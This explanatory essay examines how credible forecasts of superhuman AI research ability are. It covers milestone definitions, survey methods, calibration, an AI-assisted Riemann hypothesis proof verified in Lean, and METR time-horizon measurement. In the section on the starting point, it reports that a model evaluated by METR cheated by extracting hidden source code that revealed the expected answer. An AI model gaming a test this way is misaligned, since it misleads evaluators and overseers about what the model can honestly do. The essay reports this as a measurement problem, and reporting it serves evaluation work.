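# How credible are forecasts of AI systems reaching superhuman scientific ability?

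## What would count as superhuman scientific ability, and what does a forecast of it claim?

Forecasters of superhuman scientific ability predict when, or whether, AI systems will do research in a given field better than the best human researchers in it. They survey experts, extend trends in test results, and model how AI companies turn staff and computing power into better systems. Their dates differ by decades, partly because they disagree about the future and partly because they are predicting different events.

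Two forecasts from 2026 give very different dates but could both be right, because they predict different milestones. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), who work with the AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, predicted in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027. The expert panel in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) put artificial general intelligence (AGI) at 2050. The AI Futures milestone is about replacing human researchers inside an AI company. The panel's AGI has to be a commercial product that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least nine tenths of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

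Definitions don't explain all of the disagreement, though. Lifland and colleagues also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028, an event close to the one the panel forecast. They wrote six months after the panel answered and had newer evidence. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, looked at the same new evidence and puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) attribute some of the disagreement in the field to definitions, but they add that people in the same organisations still reach very different conclusions from the same data. Language models drafted their RAND report, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, and researchers then checked it.

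### The steps of research

A research project involves choosing a question, forming a hypothesis, running a test that could count against it, interpreting the result, and persuading other researchers. Real projects are messier than this, but the steps require different skills, and an AI system can be far better than any human at one and poor at another.

AlphaFold 2 predicts a protein's structure from its amino-acid sequence. Its database covers more than 200 million proteins, far more than people could work out by hand. But *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) says that with predictive systems in general, humans usually set the problem, select the training data and decide what counts as success. Adam, a robot that King and his colleagues built to study yeast genes, did more of the scientific process itself, but only in a small area of yeast biology. It weighed competing hypotheses,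 chose experiments to distinguish between them, ran those experiments and revised the hypotheses' probabilities.

King considers current AI superhuman at searching literature, checking formal deductions, analysing huge datasets and running simulations without tiring. He thinks humans still have better hands-on experimental know-how, are more flexible, and are better at spotting questions that are important rather than merely tractable. King has spent decades trying to automate science and believes the effort is ahead of schedule, so his list of human advantages is unlikely to stem from scepticism.

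Researchers who test AI agents (systems that plan and carry out multi-step work) seem to see a similar weakness. Before the experiments in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), twelve of its coauthors predicted how an agent would do on research questions in AI. Seven expected that if the agent fell short of the highest standard, the cause would be its creativity and judgment, while one expected the cause to be its execution. Although they had the same description of the system, two put its chance of success at 10% or less and one put it at 95%.

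King sorts AI systems by how many of the steps they cover:

- An AI scientific assistant does jobs such as literature search or data analysis under close human direction.
- An agentic scientific system carries out a multi-step computational project, perhaps as far as a written paper, and need not touch the physical world.
- A self-driving laboratory chooses, runs and analyses physical experiments within a set domain.
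- An AI Scientist joins scientific knowledge, hypotheses, experiments, interpretation and the revision of theory, with a specified degree of autonomy.

None of these labels implies a level of skill. An AI Scientist in King's sense could be worse at science than a graduate student, so a forecast of "AI scientists" is not by itself a forecast of superhuman ability.

### Tasks, discoveries and the pace of a field

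Ability on tasks is the easiest of these to measure. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that leading models already beat PhD-level experts on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions, but it calls forecasts of research-level performance uncertain. Output of discoveries means the number and importance of new, true results, and a model can score high on tests without producing any.

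The pace of a field depends on its bottlenecks, the steps that limit the whole process however fast the others become. Suppose a project spends half its time waiting for experiments, and AI makes everything else ten times faster. The project would still take 55% as long as before, making it only about 1.8 times as fast.

The most discussed evidence of November 2026 came from four researchers at METR, a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities. They spent 11 weeks at the AI company Anthropic and concluded that AI development there was going roughly twice as fast as in previous years. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that they measured this by scores on well-specified tests. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but said it was hard to tell exactly how much. A doubling on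 this measure means that models are improving at tests twice as fast. It doesn't show that Anthropic makes discoveries twice as often, or that AI research everywhere has doubled its pace.

The opposite mistake is to equate a speed-up in overall progress with the same gain in staff productivity. Lifland and colleagues attribute a 1.7-fold speed-up at Anthropic to AI, and they stress that this is a much bigger change than making each employee 1.7 times more productive. Progress also depends on other inputs, such as computing power for experiments, so speeding it up 1.7-fold requires a larger gain in the work that AI assists.

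Fields also differ in how people check that a result is right. In mathematics, a proof establishes the result, and software can check the proof. Mowshowitz reported in thezvi's *AI #196*, in November 2026, that the mathematician Levent Alpöge and Anthropic's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, and that Anthropic had since used Claude to cut the proof from 17.4 million lines of Lean to 76,000. Lean is a language in which a computer verifies every step, so it can check even a proof too long for any referee to read.

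AI research relies on experiments that run on computers, so nobody has to handle a sample. But these experiments can use a lot of computing power, and a better score may not reflect a better idea. In experimental science, researchers have to wait for results from cells, instruments or patients.

Current AI systems do much better on tasks whose results are easy to check. A common measure of ability is the time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that the 50% horizon is around 20 times longer on software tasks that can be verified easily and with few resources than on METR's standard set. The author had expected a factor of about four. The estimate covers only software, so applying it to the sciences is an inference,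 but it is a reason to expect progress to come earlier in mathematics than in biology, and to be wary of any forecast about "science" that names no field.

### The milestones

The AI Futures Project avoids the term AGI in its modelling and uses narrower milestones. AI Impacts, a research group that has surveyed AI researchers since 2016, uses broader ones. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) sets them out.

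| Milestone | Condition | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Automated coder (AC) | A leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding | Whether AI can choose which experiments to run |
| Superhuman AI researcher (SAR) | A company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI | Every science other than AI research |
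| Top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) | AI matches or beats top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | Physical work, including work at the laboratory bench |
| High-level machine intelligence | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, without help | Whether anyone adopts them |
| Full automation of labor | For every occupation, people could build machines that do it better and more cheaply | Whether anyone adopts them |

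A superhuman AI researcher (SAR) differs from an automated coder mostly in research taste, meaning skill in choosing directions, selecting experiments and learning from them. In the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), a SAR using 1% of the company's computing power must match the taste of a staff whose researchers are all as good as the company's best.

These definitions are more precise than "AGI", but an outsider would struggle to check them. A company is unlikely to dismiss its engineers just to test whether it can do without them, so someone has to infer the answer from other measurements. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, concede that nobody knows what time horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite one does. The model's working definition of TED-AI is arguably an easier standard than matching top experts at nearly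 everything, because it requires AI that can automate 95% of remote jobs in the United States after three months of preparation.

Survey forecasts can depend heavily on how the question is worded. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that in the December 2024 survey round, the researchers' 50% date was 2042 for high-level machine intelligence, which is defined by tasks, and 2098 for the automation of all occupations. The gap is surprising because machines that can do every task can presumably do every occupation. Grace and colleagues found a similar gap in earlier rounds and say they do not know what explains it. One possible explanation is that only the question about tasks told respondents to assume that science continues "without major negative disruption".

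### Reading a probabilistic forecast

A forecaster who names one year is usually summarizing a range of probabilities. The year may be the median, which has half of the probability before it and half after, or the mode, which is the single most likely date. In December 2025 Eli Lifland put a 10% chance on an automated coder by mid-2027, 50% by mid-2032 and 90% by 2085. With a tail that long, the mode is normally earlier than the median. Readers of *AI 2027* could easily miss the difference. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, has AI take over coding in 2027, while Daniel Kokotajlo's own median for a similar milestone was 2028 and Lifland's was 2030. Forecasters can describe a likely year in detail without contradicting their view that the event will probably come later.

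A survey's median involves more processing. AI Impacts asks each respondent for several pairs of years and probabilities. Analysts fit a curve to each person's answers and then combine the curves. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) explains that both steps require judgement calls.

Many forecasts also apply only if some other condition holds. The AI Futures date assumes "no substantial deliberate slowdown", so a late arrival won't count against the forecast if governments or companies impose one. The panel's 2050 date assumes that AGI arrives before 2100, which the median expert considered 80% likely. Multiplying that 80% by the 50% chance of arrival by 2050 under this assumption gives an overall chance of about 40%. This figure is rough because it combines medians from two questions.

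A conditional forecast doesn't show what the condition would cause. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026) illustrates this with elections and recessions. A bad economy may bring a party to power and then persist, without the party having caused it. Similarly, if alarming progress makes a pause in AI development more likely, then progress will be less alarming, on average, in futures without a pause. Comparing arrival dates with and without a pause will therefore misstate how much delay the pause itself would cause.

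Resolution criteria are the rules for deciding whether a forecast event has happened. According to 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, the criteria for a much-cited AGI question on the forecasting site Metaculus are too strict because they include robotics, and AI could help automate research long before it met them. They are also too loose, because they don't require novel scientific insight, so AI could meet them without being able to do research. The AGI question put to the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel depends on whether a majority of panelists will agree that AGI exists, so the answers are partly forecasts of opinion. According to comments on the institute's *Introducing LEAP*, it had to reword an earlier result because the question had asked what share of panelists would agree, but the write-up had treated the answers as the probability of the event.

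Company predictions often include no criteria. Anthropic's prediction of "powerful AI" by early 2027 was too imprecise to be proved false, so Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* proposes a more precise version and gives it a probability of about 6%.

A forecaster is well calibrated if events happen about as often as the stated probabilities imply, so about 95% of the events they call 95% likely should happen. The Brier score measures accuracy on each question as the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% gives a score of 0.25.

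According to Astral Codex Ten, top forecasters in the summer of 2026 gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics, that year. The blog counts this among their failures. The forecast's squared error is (0.05 − 1)² = 0.9025, close to the worst possible score of 1. Without a solution that year, it would have been 0.0025. But a forecaster who gives 5% to each of twenty events, one of which happens, is perfectly calibrated and has an average squared error of 0.0475. However, AI capabilities tend to advance together, so twenty misses about AI in the same few years may be one mistake counted twenty times. This makes both the misses and the successes weaker evidence than they look.

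### Tests of credibility

A forecast of scientific ability is more credible when it defines that ability in a way an outsider can check, states its assumptions openly, shows how sensitive it is to them, and has a track record. Sarma and colleagues cover much of this in their call for sensitivity analysis, independent validation and systematic comparison of predictions with outcomes.

The AI Futures Project is fairly open about its forecast. It publishes its model, lets visitors change the inputs, and acknowledges that data support only some of them and that the rest are intuitive guesses. Readers can therefore easily check how much the forecast depends on its inputs. For example, Kokotajlo and his close colleague Lifland make different guesses about how quickly AI improves at research taste. In one of the project's comparisons, replacing Kokotajlo's estimate with Lifland's lower one lengthened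 the time between automated coder and superintelligence from 1 year to 1.75 years.

Sarma and colleagues find too few resolved forecasts in the field to judge calibration. In the early results, forecasts have erred in both directions. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measured progress was roughly 65% of the pace in their scenario, a figure they later raised to about 75%. The experts in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* underestimated progress on a hard programming benchmark. Their median forecast was 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030, but a model reached 33% soon after the survey closed.

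## What research can AI systems already do?

The strongest evidence for superhuman ability comes from mathematics. Since September 2026, people using AI have solved hundreds of long-standing open problems, according to Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge*. The most famous is the Riemann hypothesis, which Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved with Claude in November. The evidence is much weaker in AI research and experimental science.

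### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis is about how prime numbers are distributed. Primes become rarer as numbers get larger. They make up 25% of the numbers up to 100 but only about 7.8% of those up to a million. Mathematicians have a good formula for estimating the number of primes below any given number, and the hypothesis limits how much the true count can differ from that estimate.

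In 1859 Bernhard Riemann connected this question to the zeta function:

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

This sum works only when the real part of s is greater than 1, but mathematicians extend the function to every other complex number except 1 itself. The extended function equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. Riemann's hypothesis is that all its other zeros have a real part of 1/2. If he was right, the usual estimate of the number of primes below x is off by at most about √x times a slowly growing factor. For example, there are about 38 billion primes below a trillion, and the estimate would be off by little more than a million at most.

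Yates (2026) points out in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* that mathematicians have proved hundreds of results that hold only if the Riemann hypothesis is true. The hypothesis is also a Millennium Prize Problem, so the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for solving it.

### What Alpöge steered and what Claude supplied

Alpöge announced the proof on 20 November in a four-page note on his website. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* describes how he and Claude divided the work. Alpöge started from Sergei Stepanov's 1969 proof of a similar statement in a simpler branch of mathematics that mirrors the whole numbers. Stepanov used a technique from calculus that doesn't work for the whole numbers themselves. Alpöge says he replaced it with a chain of mathematical transformations.

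Claude worked out how long this chain needed to be. IBTimes UK's *What Is the Riemann Hypothesis?* (2026) identifies the transformations as theta lifts and says Claude suggested a length of the square root of X, a quantity in the argument. Claude also supplied other important steps towards the end, some in areas that Alpöge admits he hasn't mastered, such as higher-rank automorphic forms. He warned in a footnote that his account of Claude's parts "might make zero sense". According to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), the collaboration took about six weeks.

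An expert chose the problem and the general approach, and the model then did mathematics that was beyond him. Steven Strogatz, a mathematician at Cornell, thought Alpöge had clearly played a central role in telling Claude which ideas to explore. He compared the pair to a skilled jockey on a very fast horse, in a news article reposted in Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?*

How much credit Alpöge and Claude each deserve matters for forecasts. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* reports that Terence Tao, a mathematician at UCLA, said in March that mathematicians prize the Riemann hypothesis partly because they expect a proof to need a new type of mathematics or a new connection between distant areas. If Tao was right, somebody had to supply that new idea. Alpöge says that he decided to adapt Stepanov's method and that Claude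 did most of the work of making it succeed. This makes the proof very strong evidence of Claude's technical ability but much weaker evidence of its research taste.

The account comes from one person, Alpöge, who works for Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. Mint (2026) reports that he found the proof late on 15 November and asked the chief executive, Dario Amodei, whether he could announce it, because Anthropic was about to list on the stock market. Outsiders have checked the proof, but they can't check in the same way how he and Claude divided the work. Alpöge used an unreleased version of Claude, so other mathematicians couldn't simply repeat the project to see how far Claude would have got alone or with a less skilled partner.

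### How outsiders checked the proof

Alpöge released the proof as about 17 million lines of Lean, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day. The code's only direct dependency is Mathlib, a shared library of definitions and theorems in Lean. The Lean community's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes what they checked.

Their first concern was whether the code proved the right statement. Lean confirms that a proof establishes the statement at the top of the file, but it doesn't check whether that statement is the Riemann hypothesis or something easier. Mathlib already contained a formal statement of the hypothesis, which experts in Lean and number theory had vetted. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) had described this statement long before Alpöge's announcement, so nobody could have written it to suit his proof. The community put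 it in a separate file and used two independent programs to compare it with the theorem in Alpöge's code, and the two statements matched exactly.

Dozens of people then compiled the code without errors and obtained the same exported proof. The export contains only the raw proof, so any malicious code in the original files couldn't interfere with the checks. The community ran several proof checkers on the export, including Lean's official one and others written by third parties in different programming languages. A bug in one checker is unlikely to be in another, as Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains. Two of the checkers come with a formal proof that they cannot accept a false proof, provided standard set theory is sound.

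Other mathematicians ran their own checks. Andrew Sutherland of MIT found that the five main theorems rely only on Lean's three standard axioms, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026). *Гипотеза Римана* (2026) reports that some of his additional runs were still going on 22 November, but the finished ones had found no errors. Michael Rubinstein at the University of Waterloo repeated the checks and also found no errors.

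The certificate of 21 November covers the classical hypothesis. Alpöge also claims a generalized version for Dirichlet L-functions, a family whose simplest member is the zeta function. Sutherland's checks support that claim for the whole family, but the corresponding hypothesis remains open for the much wider classes of L-functions that mathematicians also study.

The Clay Mathematics Institute still listed the Riemann hypothesis as unsolved on 22 November. Its rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians before it considers an award. Its president, Martin Bridson, later told the BBC that the rules came from "a pre-AI era" and that the institute hadn't decided what to do, according to The Week's *What does AI’s proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?* His hesitation is about who should get the prize for a result that depended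 heavily on Claude, and isn't evidence of an error in the proof.

### A proof without an explanation

Mathematicians now know that the Riemann hypothesis is true, but they can't yet explain why. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician who has long promoted Lean, as saying "we don't even know why the theorem is true". *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (IBTimes Australia, 2026) reports that no journal had published a complete human-readable account by December. James Maynard, an Oxford number theorist and Fields Medalist, was excited by the result but found it "slightly unsatisfying" that it came from AI.

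Alpöge says he released only the code because a written version would have been unreadable. He first gave its length as more than 250,000 pages. Within days he withdrew that figure as a joke, but newspapers were still repeating it in December. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) puts the true length at about 60,000 pages. Alpöge added that most of the material was probably unnecessary, and Anthropic's later reduction of the Lean code to 76,000 lines suggests he was right. Other researchers have started on shorter versions, and Rubinstein has released a draft guide to the methods.

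Some philosophers think the missing explanation disqualifies the result. De Toffoli and Duede (2026) argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that a proof must be something people can share, understand and gain insight from. By this definition, Alpöge and Claude haven't yet proved anything. Brian Conrad, a number theorist at Stanford, called it outrageous to release a proof that its author didn't fully understand.

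De Toffoli and Duede are right that mathematicians want to know why a result is true as well as whether it is. In a lecture last summer, Tao similarly urged mathematicians to give less credit for being first to a proof and more for the work of digesting it. But De Toffoli and Duede's definition doesn't change what the checkers established, which is that the hypothesis is true and so are all the results that depended on it. Their objection does matter for forecasts of scientific ability, because explaining a result so that others can build on it is part of research, and the Riemann proof doesn't show that AI does this well. It doesn't show that AI can't do it, either, since Alpöge seems to have made little effort to get a readable version before he announced the proof.

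Hours after Alpöge's announcement, Ravi Vakil of Stanford released a 900-page draft of a competing proof by Alessandro Masullo, an independent mathematician in Rome who had worked on the Riemann hypothesis for almost 12 years without AI. Conrad, who had supervised Masullo's doctorate, considered the argument credible and free of major gaps. Several people have since used AI to find possible problems in the draft, according to TechRadar's *Claude may have cracked a $1 million math problem*. If Masullo can repair it, a single human mathematician will have proved the hypothesis, though it will have taken him more than a decade, compared with about six weeks for Alpöge and Claude.

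### Navier–Stokes and OpenAI's manuscripts

The Riemann proof is unusually well checked. Other AI results in mathematics vary a good deal in this respect.

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how liquids and gases flow, and another Millennium Prize Problem asks whether their solutions can break down, for instance if the fluid's speed becomes infinite in a finite time. In September OpenAI announced that its AI agents had resolved a version of the problem in which a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. HotNews.ro's *Dispută în lumea matematicii* reports that the work took less than four days. On the day of the announcement, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University posted papers on how certain fluid equations break down under an outside force.

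A dispute over credit followed. Buckmaster saw similarities between OpenAI's project and his own work. He also alleged that Sébastien Bubeck, a researcher at OpenAI, had pressed him to drop Alpöge as a coauthor because Alpöge worked for Anthropic. Bubeck called the allegations "false and inflammatory". The dispute makes it hard to say how much of OpenAI's result originated with its agents, even if the mathematics is correct.

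On 20 November, the day of the Riemann announcement, Alpöge and Buckmaster claimed a stronger result than OpenAI's. Their 79-page paper claims that a fluid that starts out calm can reach infinite speed with no outside force. But the proof depends on a numerical certificate that they had not yet released when Hindustan Times published *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems faster than they can understand why*, and nobody outside the team had then reported confirming that the formal statement matched the real problem. The paper therefore deserves less confidence than the Riemann proof, although some coverage treats the two as equally secure.

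OpenAI's largest contribution came on 6 October, when it released 722 manuscripts written by an unreleased model. HotNews.ro reported that the model solved 377 problems. The results included the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis. The full hypothesis places all the zeta function's nontrivial zeros on the central line of the region where they could lie, while the weaker form only places them at least a fixed distance from the region's edge. Jonathan Keating, a mathematician at Oxford, had never expected to see a proof in his lifetime.

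Many of the manuscripts come with Lean proofs, and OpenAI acknowledged that those without them could contain errors. Neal McBurnett downloaded all the Lean proofs and found them internally consistent, though he says he didn't understand any of them. The Lean community checked more than consistency for the Riemann hypothesis. An expert still has to compare each formal statement with the problem it is supposed to settle. Mistakes in that comparison would be easier to miss for most of the 377 problems, because they had no statement in Mathlib that specialists had vetted as carefully as the Riemann hypothesis.

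These releases also give little idea of how often the model fails. To judge its success rate, we need to know how many problems it attempted and how people chose them, as well as how many it solved. A system that solves a few hundred problems out of a thousand succeeds far more often than one that solves a few hundred out of a hundred thousand, although either would be impressive by the standards of human mathematics.

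According to Keating, researchers who analyzed the quasi-Riemann proof found many familiar ideas that people had considered but never had the courage, foresight or mental capacity to combine. The model's ability to combine them could be a form of creativity, or it could come from working with far more material at once than a person can. Keating's first impression was that the Riemann proof worked very differently. If that holds up as mathematicians come to understand the proof better, it will be harder to explain AI's success as the recombination of known methods.

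Yates concludes that AI has overtaken humans in arguably the hardest kind of mental work. This is close to right for finding proofs. No human mathematician has matched AI's recent output, which includes solutions to problems that the best mathematicians had failed to solve for generations. But mathematicians also decide which statements are worth proving and which approach to try, and they explain the results to each other. Humans had already posed most of the hundreds of problems that AI solved, and in the Riemann case a human also supplied the approach.

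### AI research and experimental science

Mathematics suits current AI systems because software can check proofs, an advantage that may not carry over to other fields. A model can produce thousands of flawed arguments on the way to a good one, and the proof checker Lean will easily reject the flawed ones, so neither the model nor its user needs good judgement about every attempt. Understanding AI raises the possibility that the ability behind the Riemann proof won't extend far beyond abstract domains such as mathematics and coding.

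Research on AI is a useful test because it consists largely of coding but has no automatic check, like the one Lean provides for proofs, on whether a finding is interesting or an experiment tested an idea fairly. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, agents did the engineering on unpublished research questions, but the researchers who had worked on those questions rejected the results. Most of the coauthors who made predictions had expected the agents to be weaker at judgement than at execution.

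An earlier system, Sakana AI's AI Scientist, wrote a paper that passed peer review in 2025. With the organisers' agreement, the Tokyo company submitted three papers to a workshop at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. The system had written all three, from the hypothesis to the final text. One scored high enough for acceptance, and Sakana then withdrew it, as planned. Sakana said that it had picked the three most promising papers from a larger set, that workshops accept a much higher share of submissions than the main conference does, and that it judged none of the three good enough for the main conference. The experiment shows that an AI system could produce a passable minor paper in 2025, which is a long way from the work of the best human researchers. Today's models are much stronger, so the experiment is weak evidence about their upper limit.

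In experimental science, AI is superhuman at some kinds of prediction. AlphaFold, for example, predicts protein structures better than people can, but it learned from structures that people had spent decades determining. Neither AlphaFold nor King's robot Adam shows that AI can carry out a whole experimental project better than the best humans.

AI systems can already match or exceed the best humans at finding proofs and writing them so that a computer can check them, at least when an expert gives them a suitable problem. They also lead at some forms of prediction and large-scale analysis in the sciences. In AI research they can do much of the engineering, but nobody has shown that their research as a whole matches that of the best researchers. The evidence is weakest for research taste and physical experiments. A forecaster who expects AI to become superhuman in these two areas soon has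 to argue that this will follow from progress elsewhere, since the Riemann proof doesn't demonstrate it directly.

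## How do forecasters extrapolate from benchmark trends?

The simplest way to forecast AI progress is to plot past results and extend the line. This is hard to do with a single benchmark, which is a standard set of test problems, because scores can't go above 100% and so level off once models solve nearly all of the problems. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* points out that scores on the harder test that replaces it aren't comparable with the old ones. Forecasters therefore rely heavily on METR's time horizon and the Epoch Capabilities Index, which each combine many tests into one long series.

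### How METR measures a time horizon

METR introduced the time horizon, usually given for a 50% success rate, in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). It counts human working time, and the model itself may finish much sooner. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method:

1. METR hires people to do the tasks, which come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They have about five years' experience on average. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times. For tasks without reliable human times, METR uses expert estimates or times from its quality checks.
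2. An AI agent makes six attempts at each task. Software scores the attempts, and people review any that look like cheating.
3. METR fits a logistic curve to each agent's results. The curve is S-shaped and falls from near 100% success on very short tasks to near 0% on very long ones. The 50% horizon is where it crosses 50%.
4. METR plots the leading models' horizons against their release dates, on a scale where every doubling takes up the same height. Exponential growth appears as a straight line on this scale, and the slope gives the doubling time.

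The curve in step 3 has a simple formula:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = b × log₂(H / t)

Here p is the chance of success, t is the human time for the task, H is the 50% horizon, and b is how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals H, the right-hand side is zero and p is 50%. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) reports that METR gave GPT-5 a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes. These figures imply that b is about 0.57, so the curve predicts that GPT-5 will succeed on about 36% of tasks that take people four and a half hours.

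A model's success rate can vary widely among tasks as long as its 50% horizon. On tasks that take 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines scores from many benchmarks into its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). A statistical model estimates each benchmark's difficulty and each AI model's ability together, so Epoch can compare two AI models even if they were tested on different benchmarks. The index covers more kinds of work than METR's tasks do, but its points have no everyday meaning.

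Forecasters often convert benchmark trends into time horizons. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, reports a rule of thumb that five index points correspond to one doubling of the 80% time horizon. According to a Russian news report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), Epoch estimates progress since late 2024 at 14 points a year, and OpenAI, using its own version of the index, estimates 16.4 points a year since August 2025. At five points per doubling, the horizon would double every 4.3 months at Epoch's rate and every 3.7 months at OpenAI's.

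This is close to METR's own recent estimates, but it only weakly confirms them, because the rule of thumb comes from models whose horizons METR had already measured. The rule is more useful for estimating the horizons of models METR hasn't tested. Benjamin Todd, the founder of 80,000 Hours, used Anthropic's internal version of the index to estimate that the most powerful available models can complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours.

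### From 16 hours to a work month

Suppose a forecaster wants to know when AI will have a 50% horizon of one full-time work month, or about 167 hours (a twelfth of a 2,000-hour year). METR evaluated Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in March 2026 and placed its horizon at 16 hours or more. Going from 16 hours to 167 takes log₂(167 / 16), or about 3.4, doublings.

The forecast date depends on how long the time horizon takes to double. METR (2026) re-estimated 14 models' horizons in January on a larger set of tasks and found a doubling time of 89 days since 2024 and 196 days since 2019. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) gives four months as the possible doubling time in 2024.

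A forecaster could also require 80% success. Naam puts Mythos Preview's 80% horizon at 4 hours, which leaves about 5.4 doublings.

| Doubling time | Work month at 50% success | Work month at 80% success |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days | January 2027 | July 2027 |
| 4 months | May 2027 | End of 2027 |
| 196 days | January 2028 | Early 2029 |

The dates span about two years, even though they all come from the same model and the same set of tests. Raising the required success rate delays the date for month-long tasks by six months at the fastest pace and by about a year at the slowest. These dates are estimates of when a model might complete a month-long task of the kind METR uses, and forecasters need a further argument to predict when AI will become a superhuman researcher. The AI Futures Project, for example, uses time horizons as one input to a larger forecasting model.

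### How well do we know the starting point?

METR has few tasks that are long enough to test the best models. Its January update raised the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31, but METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described the enlarged set as "nearly saturated". METR now treats any measurement above 16 hours as unreliable.

The estimates were already very uncertain below that level. Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours, but the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours (Lee, 2026, *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*). That range spans 3.7 doublings, more than the distance from 16 hours to a work month.

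Cheating makes the problem worse. METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June and caught it cheating more often than any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. On one task, for instance, the model extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. METR calculated the 50% horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
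|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Far outside the reliable range |

With the standard method and an 89-day doubling time, a model like Sol would reach a work month around June 2027. If cheating counts as success, Sol had already passed that length. Counting cheating as failure makes sense for estimating how much honest work the model will deliver. But it could understate what the model can do, since a model that cheats on a task might also have been able to solve it properly. METR doesn't consider any of the three figures robust.

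The human completion times add another source of error. METR treats each task's length as if it were known exactly, although it may come from only a few people's attempts. ErnestScribbler (2026) redid the analysis to allow for this in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*. If the human times were systematically off by as much as individual people differ from one another, every horizon would change by a factor of 2.3, up or down. This would shift the date when horizons reach a work month by about three and a half months at the fastest pace in the first table and by almost eight at the slowest.

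The doubling time changed much less, by under 10% in every version of the analysis. An error that makes all tasks look twice as long raises the whole trend line without changing its slope. The slope would change if the error grew with task length, which could happen if METR gave its hardest tasks to its best people. ErnestScribbler couldn't check for this without more data from METR.

The time a task takes people, even if measured perfectly, may not show how hard it is for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed results for 228 tasks and 26 AI models without assuming that every tenfold increase in human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Tasks that take people 30 minutes were barely harder for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes. Outside that range, difficulty rose fairly steadily with human time. Going from 3-minute to 30-minute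 tasks is therefore much easier for AI than going from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases.

METR has since lengthened its tests. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published a new round of evaluations in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the new round includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, and that some capabilities are still improving exponentially.

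### Will the trend continue?

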